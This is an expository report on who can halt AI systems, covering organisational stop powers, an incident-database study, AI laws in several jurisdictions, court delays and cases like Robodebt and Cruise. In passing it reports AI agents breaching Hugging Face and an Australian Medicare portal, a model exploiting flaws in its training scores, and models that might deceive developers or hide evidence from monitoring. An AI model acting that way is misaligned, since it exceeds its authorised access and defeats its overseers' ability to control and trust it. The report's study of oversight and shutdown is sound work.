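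In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) surveyed pilots and managers online to find the reasons. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, and managers paid little attention when crews ignored them. FlightGlobal reported that crews who continued the approach also discussed possible threats much less than crews who went around. These answers may be biased, because a pilot who has landed safely may remember the approach as less worrying than it was.

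Some crews probably had good reason to continue their approach. Pilots report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. At that rate, going around on all 4,000 unstable approaches would produce about 400 such outcomes instead of 12. Blajev and Curtis accept that existing guidance may encourage go-arounds when landing would carry very little risk.

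They nevertheless estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They seem to have multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around would have avoided (83%). The estimate is too high unless go-arounds would prevent other approach and landing accidents just as often. But even a much smaller benefit would justify attention to a rule that crews break 97% of the time.

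### Four remedies

An organisation can authorise the person on duty in advance to halt a system. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a station manager shutting down the escalators about 57 seconds after somebody fell. The benefits agency would need only a one-line rule allowing the duty manager to suspend refusals for an hour without asking anyone.

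This saves the time spent seeking permission, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will act. The riders at Davis were already allowed to press the button, just as pilots are already allowed to go around. People also need a way to stop the system. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account. A switch on the oven would help the child more than any rule about who may stop the agent.

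Protection from blame matters because many sensible halts will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a mistaken halt costs £1,000 in staff time, while leaving a real fault running costs £19,000 more than halting it. If p is the probability that the fault is real, a halt is worthwhile when

p × £19,000 > (1 − p) × £1,000

which means whenever p is above 5%. Close to that threshold, about 19 halts in 20 will be mistaken, although the manager was right to order them. An employer who reprimands staff for each one will teach them to wait for proof.

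The MBTA publicly praised the rider who stopped the escalator in July, according to Elevator World (2026). Praise is easy when the danger was real, so a better test of an employer is how it treats somebody who halted a healthy system. London's transport byelaws sensibly penalise people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". AI operators can enforce such a rule more easily than a station can, because a signed halt order identifies the sender. Blajev and Curtis also recommend that airlines follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, which reveals missed halts as well as mistaken ones. They do not measure how much this changes pilots' behaviour.

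They think automatic alerts could be the most effective remedy. This too is a judgement, but Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 e-mails, which shows how little a weak prompt achieves. OpenAI goes further by making a pause the default. The Next Web (2026) reported that when OpenAI's monitoring pages the staff on call, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

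After its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company was assessing its own system. The default also doesn't help when staff are confident but wrong. The on-call staff who advised against stopping the test run on 27 June might have dismissed the alert as false under the new rule too.

A thirty-minute limit is reasonable only for some systems. In that time, the benefits agency would make about two more wrongful decisions, while Knight would have lost $300 million. OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that its engineers were building automated shutdown, which would avoid the wait. But it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm, and OpenAI warns developers that its monitoring can flag legitimate activity.

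Organisations also need to name the person who decides whether to halt an AI system. Infosecurity Magazine attributes some of the uncertainty in ISACA's poll to confusion over who is responsible for AI systems. An organisation can check for this by asking five employees who may halt the system at that moment and seeing whether they name the same person. The decision maker needs a deputy, and other staff should keep the power to order a short halt, or they may wait for someone who is asleep.

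### What companies disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others that can run autonomously, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which may discourage people from stopping a single faulty agent. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring or told users only when they had reached a limit.

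The researchers did not test the agents, so an agent may have a stop button that isn't documented, or a documented one that doesn't work. Some products will also have changed since. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 contained no public information.

Developers' general safety policies add little. Perez finds that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for product teams, comes closer because it calls for teams to document how long a rollback takes to reach all endpoints. This matters because the pharmacy chain's rollback looked fast until somebody timed the last terminal. However, a team could give an estimate, so a customer should ask when the team last measured the time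 and whether any endpoints were offline during the measurement.

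## Finding out who has the legal power to order a halt

An organisation rarely needs permission to halt its own AI system. The law matters when the organisation refuses, or when the people who want the halt work elsewhere. Perez used the AI Incident Database to study how often anyone intervenes and what is missing when no one does.

### What has stopped AI systems so far

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop his rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the other 1,400 independently. Both models recorded what stopped each system and, if nothing did, what could have done so. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

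Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases. Perez did not count an apology, a later patch, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was over as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop.

In the remaining 241 incidents, an institution usually stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did within a day when its chatbot Tay began producing racist messages. Regulators and governments ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped only 32, or 13%. The true share is probably higher, because a cutoff that works early enough may leave no incident to report.

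In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, somebody had a stop available and did not use it. In 506, the means to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to develop the technology to do so. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
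|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The pattern also reverses for systems that act over many steps with little supervision, where authority was missing in five cases and technology in 30. But 23 of the 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, too few for us to learn much about an agent that buys supplies or edits a database. Of the 51 physical-harm cases with missing technology, 18 involved a chatbot or similar program, and the harm in those was mostly self-harm or the result of medical advice.

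### How much the result depends on the coding rules

Across the 1,213 incidents, the two models agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped the system and 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 60% agreement is still low for the question the main argument depends on. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the coding of five. He has no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology.

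One convention strongly affects that choice. When platforms spread AI-generated content such as deepfakes, Perez always counts authority as the missing element, because victims have no takedown duty they can enforce across borders. One could just as reasonably count technology as missing, since nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, as Perez acknowledges.

Perez's supplement makes it possible to estimate the effect. Both models cited the convention in 249 of the 506 cases, and at least one did in 404. Missing authority still leads by 257 to 126 if the 249 cases are removed, but trails by 102 to 126 if all 404 are. Perez's own check reversed only the 78 cases that a related rule had settled, which lowered the share from 80% to between 68% and 77%. Many deepfake victims do lack a legal remedy, so removing all their cases goes too far, but the 80% figure is much less secure than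 his check suggests.

"Missing authority" is also a broad category. Perez illustrates it with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which American courts used for years despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered its use in sentencing in 2016 and allowed it, with cautions. That looks more like a court choosing not to use its power than a lack of authority. The models' classifications differed on whether authority was missing or unused in 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents. Where no other rule settled the classification, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, which works against his own thesis.

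The database is a skewed sample. Half of its incidents date from 2024 or later, and journalists are more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than a payslip error in a benefits office. The study is good evidence that missing authority is common, but we cannot use it to estimate how common it is among AI systems in general.

### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. He looked for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to halt. The seven with at least one of these in binding form are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide for stopping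 a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, stopping the flow of illegal content or ending a customer's right to use a system.

The survey understates the power to stop AI systems because it leaves out laws that govern an activity whether or not it involves AI. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 under vehicle rules. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, obtained an order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Courts and public authorities ordered 99 of the stops in the incident study, and most of these probably rested on older law, because few AI-specific laws were in force at the time. Someone who wants to halt a benefits system should therefore look at the law on benefits and administrative decisions before AI law.

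### The EU AI Act, step by step

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country. Under the Act, a system that a public body uses to decide benefit claims is high-risk. The contractor that supplied the system is its provider and the agency is its deployer. The national market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products comply with EU rules, supervises both.

| Article | Who acts | On what ground | What they must or may do |
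|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Contractor | The system is high-risk | Give the agency's staff a stop button or similar procedure |
| 26(5) | Agency | It has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use and tell the contractor and the authority |
| 20 | Contractor | It has reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately |
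| 79 | National authority | It finds that a risky system breaks the Act | Give the contractor or agency at most 15 working days to act, then restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself |
| 93(1)(c) | European Commission | It considers a measure on a general-purpose model necessary and appropriate | Require the model's developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

No public authority can press the stop button that article 14 requires. An authority can halt a running system only through a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system already in use.

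The 15-working-day limit applies to the correction, and the Act sets no deadline for the authority's decision. With the payslip fault, the agency wrongly refuses 200 people each working day, so if a contractor took all 15 days, the agency would wrongly refuse another 3,000 people after the authority had finished its evaluation.

Two related powers cover cases outside article 79. Under article 82, the authority can demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. It can also restrict or recall a system over persistent formal faults, such as missing technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. Missing documents may be easier to prove than wrongful refusals.

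The European Commission's *Article 93* covers general-purpose models, which developers supply for many different uses. It calls the Commission's measure a "request" and allows a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can use its powers under *Article 92* to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to source code.

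### What the EU has postponed

The duties to build a stop button and to use it do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed articles 14, 20 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

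Article 79 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*), as did Article 93. National authorities therefore have the power to act before most of the duties they would enforce begin. They can use it against practices the Act already bans, but an authority investigating the benefits system today would find few duties that the contractor had broken. Article 82 probably doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only high-risk systems and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define them.

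A high-risk system already in service when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the agency installed its system in November 2027 and did not change the design, it could run the system without the stop button for more than two and a half years. Installing a new version of the model might count as a significant change and end the exemption early.

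From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. For this kind of deepfake, it gives EU authorities the legal ground that Perez codes as missing. It will help less against a downloaded model, because an authority cannot remove every copy. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not stop the system that made them.

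### Which EU authority to approach

The Omnibus also changed who supervises many of the best-known AI products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now solely responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system, order the system's withdrawal or recall, and impose daily penalties to make the company comply.

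A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the Act has to ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office has four months to reply, and the reply only has to say whether it intends to use its powers. A system that made 100 wrongful decisions a day would make about 12,000 more in that time. A single supervisor makes sense for a product that millions of people use across the EU, but it should have to answer emergency requests faster than routine ones.

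The benefits agency would probably deal with its national authority, because its contractor built the system on another company's model. If the agency puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially, the agency becomes the provider and takes on the contractor's duty to correct or disable the system, even if only the contractor knows how. The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. It does not mention help with a shutdown, so the agency should put that in the contract.

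### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has the most direct emergency power in Perez's survey. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer or service provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could send a valid request to a company that can't carry it out. Because the power is limited to physical harm, it would cover an AI system giving dangerous medical instructions, but probably not one that wrongly refuses housing support.

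Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. The minister can use this power even when a harm doesn't threaten anyone's life, but only after an investigation has found a breach. The law treats emergency shutdown only as a subject for government-funded research.

Vietnam's AI law has been in force since March 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. Under article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The responsible state agency can also require suspension or recall when necessary, even if the company has not failed in its duties. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, a temporary provision lets the authority order a suspension or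 shutdown if it decides that they risk causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This provision applies only while those systems are being brought into compliance, for 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months elsewhere.

China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under measures from 2023, a provider of generative AI that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Rules for chatbots that imitate people, in force since July 2026, require providers to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the records. If a provider refuses to make corrections, regulators can order the whole service to stop. They usually issue warnings and an order to correct first, so the procedure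 is better suited to dealing with a company that refuses to comply than to a sudden emergency.

### The United States

Perez found no AI-specific US law, as of October 2026, that lets a public body order a halt to a running AI system. The bills that would change this are not yet law. A June 2026 presidential order sets up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models before release, and rules out using the scheme to require licences. In September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on controls and audits, but the agreement doesn't mention halting a system.

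California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law lets the recipient interrupt the model. The reports could still help somebody who has that power under another law, but only if the office that receives them passes them on quickly.

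Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. These laws require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation.

Perez found only one binding stop in the US, in California's AI Transparency Act, and it concerns labels. If a company licenses its image or video generator to another firm, and that firm disables the generator's ability to mark its output as AI-made, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the firm must stop using the system. Other customers can keep using it, and the law would not stop a correctly labelled system that produced harmful content.

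### What developers have promised

The leading developers' safety frameworks, which don't provide for halting a model already in use, say when the company will hold one back.

| Framework | What the company commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about what competitors are doing |
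| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Withhold a model from deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Even a promise to halt development can be narrower than it sounds. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued development.

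Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its risks are unacceptable. This would cover a model already in service. But each company judges the risks of its own model.

Developers sometimes withdraw an update or roll back training without a written commitment to do so. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how the training scored it, but outsiders did not learn of this until Anthropic disclosed it in August. The gap in the frameworks leaves customers and regulators with no published promise to hold these companies to, though the companies may still halt a model.

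### Who decides, and who can carry it out

A legal power to halt a system is of little use if the company that would lose business decides whether the conditions for using it are met. Under article 26(5) of the EU Act, the agency must suspend its system if the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed is dangerous. But the contractor wrote those instructions, and the agency can't inspect the model. If the contractor blames the rise in refusals on the payroll data, the agency will struggle to disagree without its own rechecks.

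Perez counts only two powers that depend on risk and leave the judgement to someone outside the company: Korea's emergency shutdown and Vietnam's temporary power over older systems. This count seems slightly too strict, because Article 82 of the EU Act also lets an authority act on its own finding that a system is dangerous, even if the company has broken no rule.

Authorities still get most of their information from the companies. Perez contrasts this with aviation, where airlines have their own engineers and an independent body investigates accidents. He also points out a problem in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic accepts there that future AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to hide evidence. In response, it requires very high standards of evidence, but these help only if somebody can check the evidence without relying on the same systems.

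People affected by a system have even less influence. The adviser at the housing charity could complain to the national authority under article 85 of the EU Act, but she would have to allege a breach of the Act, and the authority need only take her complaint into account. A backlog at the authority could also delay her complaint.

An authority that decides to order a halt needs someone to carry it out. Perez found that no law in force covers three of the six places where somebody can interrupt an agent: the servers a deployment runs on, the chips and the power supply. A regulator may also have power over a company that can't carry out the cutoff the regulator wants, as happened with Anthropic in June 2026. The EU Act specifies who must inform whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

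For the benefits agency, legal authority is the more likely obstacle, because the technical step is quick. For a driverless car or an agent spread across several companies' servers, a clear legal power to order a halt may achieve little until somebody builds the means to carry it out. In the 340 incidents where a stop was available but nobody used it, a new law or a new switch would not necessarily have made anyone act.

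The agency can settle some of this by contract until the law is updated. The contract can name the people who may order a halt, let them act on the agency's own evidence, and set a deadline for the contractor to comply and confirm the result. These terms bind only the companies that sign them, so the contractor needs matching terms with the model's developer and the cloud company. They also don't give a wrongly refused claimant the right to demand a halt. If the agency won't act, that person still needs to go to a regulator or a court.

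## How long courts and regulators take, and what accumulates meanwhile

Before a court halts an AI system, a person has to notice the harm, find a lawyer she can afford, obtain evidence that the operator holds, and persuade a judge. The operator can then appeal. If the order stands, the operator has to carry it out, and somebody has to check that it did. The system usually keeps running throughout.

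Perez explains that many agencies can issue a stop order without going to court, and that the company can challenge the order only afterwards. But he finds that both agencies and courts mostly act after an incident.

### What a judge asks before ordering an early halt

A trial can take years, so the claimant's best chance of an early halt is an interim order, a temporary order that a court makes before it decides the dispute. In US federal courts the usual test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about the harm that Navy sonar might do to whales. The claimant has to show four things:

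- She is likely to win the case.
- She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship favours her.
- The order is in the public interest.

A mere "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough. The Supreme Court called that standard "too lenient".

Suppose a tenant sued the benefits agency in a US court over the payslip fault. To show that she is likely to win, she would want the records of other refused claimants, which the agency and its contractor hold. Courts generally treat lost money as reparable because the defendant can repay it later, so her missing housing support might not count as irreparable harm, although an eviction probably would. The agency would also argue that the public needs the system's 1,800 correct decisions a day. She could answer much of that argument by asking the court to suspend only the refusals.

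English courts demand less at the start. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon*, a 1975 House of Lords decision, the claimant need only show that there is a serious question to be tried. The judge then asks whether money could later compensate either side and, if that is doubtful, whether granting or refusing the order would do less harm in the meantime. However, claimants normally have to promise to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Few people on benefits could keep that promise, though a judge can waive it. When the defendant is a public authority, judges also give weight to the public interest in letting it continue its work.

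The US test is much stricter than the rule a sensible manager would follow. When a missed fault would do far more harm than a mistaken halt, a manager may be right to halt the system at a 5% chance of a real fault. A judge who requires the party seeking the halt to show it will probably win could leave the same system running at 20% or 40%. Some of this caution is reasonable, because the judge is overriding other people's decision and knows less about the system than they do.

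An interim order can also last for years. hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an interim order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's software, and an appeals court upheld it twice. In November 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, the trial court upheld the clauses in LinkedIn's user agreement that prohibit such collection. hiQ then accepted a permanent ban.

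Compliance can take just as long. A US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2023. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen, which the trial court found Apple had designed to put customers off. The trial court did not hold Apple in contempt until April 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's challenge to the contempt ruling.

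### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example of how long an unlawful automated system can keep running despite legal challenges. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI to look for social security overpayments.

Benefits in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The scheme spread those figures evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record would show A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. It would then send her a letter asking her to explain the difference. If she could not find the payslips,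 which might be several years old, it would raise a debt. The government could take the money from her tax refund, bank account or future benefits.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Ministers received a similar warning in February 2015. The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was needed, according to the inquiry report quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A pilot started in April 2015. By the end of 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 letters a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers.

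Several bodies could have stopped it in 2017:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January. Officials misled the Ombudsman's staff, and the resulting report did not address whether the scheme was legal. The government later cited the report in the scheme's defence.
- On 8 March the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews individual benefit decisions, explicitly found averaging unlawful. By the end of May it had rejected the method in about 29 cases.
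- In June a Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold, as Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* recounts.

The tribunal came closest to stopping Robodebt, but each of its rulings dealt with one person's debt. The government neither applied the rulings to everybody else nor appealed against them, which would have let a court settle for everyone whether such debts were lawful. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy wrote that either applying the rulings or appealing could have avoided the hardship that followed. Other welfare recipients could not easily learn of the rulings. The public inquiry's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends publishing such rulings.

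In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The next month a government solicitor advised that she had a "very good" chance of winning. The department then dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling, and kept the robodebt scheme going for another eight months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). A defendant can keep avoiding a ruling this way if each claimant sues only over her own debt.

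Deanna Amato's case ended differently, with the government agreeing on 27 November 2019 to a court declaration that her debt of about A$2,500 was invalid (*Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge*, The Guardian, 2019). By then the department had stopped raising debts from averages alone, and the law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action on 19 November. The firm would be paid only if it won, and it promised to cover the other side's costs if it lost. Its own reasonable costs came to A$8.4 million, more than 3,000 times Amato's debt. Justice Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the class action on other terms.

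The scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It made claims against an average of 270 people a day over its life. The daily number varied, but at that average, about 266,000 people would have received unlawful demands after the tribunal's ruling of March 2017, and about 66,000 in the eight months after the government's own solicitor came to expect that the government would lose.

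### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake but stopped sooner. From October 2013, its MiDAS software searched claimants' records for discrepancies and issued many fraud findings that no employee checked. The accused had to repay their benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Some never saw the agency's questions because the software posted them to online accounts the claimants no longer used.

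Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015 (*Zynda v. Arwood*), and the agency had stopped issuing fully automated findings by that September. When the state reviewed 22,427 of the findings, it overturned 93%, or nearly 21,000.

A second lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages. It began in September 2015 and went to the state's Supreme Court twice, first over whether the claimants had sued in time and then over whether the state could owe damages. It ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022, seven years after the automated findings stopped.

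### Cruise, October 2023

California's DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. The suspension order shows how the agency spent that time (California DMV, 2023).

The crash happened on the evening of 2 October. According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video the next day that left out the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked for the full footage, which it received on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits 11 days later. Cruise said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). If the DMV's account is right, nearly half of the time between the crash and the suspension was spent waiting for evidence that only Cruise had.

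The California DMV's rules required immediate suspension if public safety demanded it. The DMV found that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and it did not have to show that another crash was likely. Cruise could request a hearing within 60 days, but the request would not lift the suspension. According to the department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could return.

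Cruise needed a permit to operate, so once the DMV had suspended it, further delay cost the company money. In Robodebt, delay harmed the people who received the letters, because the Australian government could continue without anyone's permission.

The DMV acted quickly after the crash. But according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had already asked another state regulator to make driverless cars meet safety requirements before letting them expand there.

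### Images made with Grok, January 2026

Generative AI can do harm on a much larger scale in the same three weeks. Around the end of 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to digitally undress real people in photographs, including children. The research group AI Forensics found that 53% of the images in a sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites researchers' estimate that Grok produced up to 6,700 undressing images an hour, which would be about 161,000 a day.

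Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Each total in the table is the upper estimate multiplied by the number of days since that first contact. The totals show roughly how much could accumulate between steps, but the true figures may be much lower because the rate probably varied.

| Date in January 2026 | Step | Images since 5 January at the upper rate |
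|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom contacts X | 0 |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline for an explanation | 643,000 |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 1.1 million |
| 15 | X announces restrictions | 1.6 million |

Ofcom moved quickly for a regulator, but it did not order X to stop at any point in the ten days between its first contact and X's restrictions. Each of those days could have added as many as 161,000 images.

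X's restrictions were also incomplete. They reportedly applied to the Grok account that replies publicly on X but not to the separate Grok assistant, and on the morning of 15 January users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open. On 3 February, Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the Act has limits in how it applies to AI chatbots. In mid-October, nine months after opening the investigation, it gave a further update in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

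The Grok images were public, so Ofcom could see the problem for itself. A breach of a private system may stay hidden until the company reports it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September, at least 63 days later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age (2026), but until then no Australian authority could have investigated or ordered anything. A reporting deadline such as New York's 72 hours would help only once the developer had recognised the incident.

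### The cases side by side

| Case | First harm | First warning | Activity stopped | Order or ruling | People affected | Money repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | November 2019 | 27 November 2019 | About 433,000 | A$708 million by November 2020 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | By April 2015, when claimants sued | By September 2015 | None before the stop | At least 20,000 | About $21 million, plus the $20 million settlement |
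| Cruise | 2 October 2023 | Before the crash, from the city | 24 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | One person injured | Not applicable |
| Grok images | By late December 2025 | By 5 January 2026, from Ofcom | Partly, on 15 January 2026 | None before the restrictions | Unknown | Not applicable |

Only Cruise stopped because it was ordered to. The other operators stopped or cut back during a lawsuit or investigation, before any order. The date of the order is a poor measure of how much the law achieved, because filing a strong case can end a harmful practice months before a judge rules.

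But operators don't always stop early when they can. In March 2019 the Australian government had good reason to expect defeat, but it carried on until November. It is also hard to prove that legal pressure caused any particular stop, because all three operators faced heavy public criticism at the same time.

### Orders to delete a model

Some orders arrive after the harmful use has ended and try to remove what the company gained from it. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' pictures without proper consent to train a face-recognition model. Deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the model, so in May 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly from the biometric data it had collected from users.

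A February 2024 order gave the pharmacy chain Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images it had collected for its face-recognition system and any models derived from them. Rite Aid had used the system in some stores from 2012 to 2020, so the order came more than three years after the company stopped using it, too late to help customers whom staff had wrongly suspected of shoplifting. The accompanying five-year ban on face recognition in its stores does more to protect future customers, and outsiders can check it more easily by looking for cameras, contracts and staff instructions.

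Deletion is much harder to check. A face-recognition model can fit on a memory stick, and an employee could copy it in minutes at any time during the 90 days. An inspector can confirm that a named file has gone from a named server but can't search every laptop and cloud account. Someone could also train a copy further until nobody recognises it. Comparing the suspect model's answers with the original's might reveal a connection, but the inspector would need a copy of the original, which the order requires the company to destroy.

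In practice both orders rely on the company's sworn statement that it has deleted everything. The threat of a perjury charge should deter most managers from lying, but it won't reveal a copy they don't know about. Perez thinks an agency that supervises a company for years could learn to verify deletion, whereas a court that issues a single order may lack the expertise and access to do so.

### Correcting thousands of decisions

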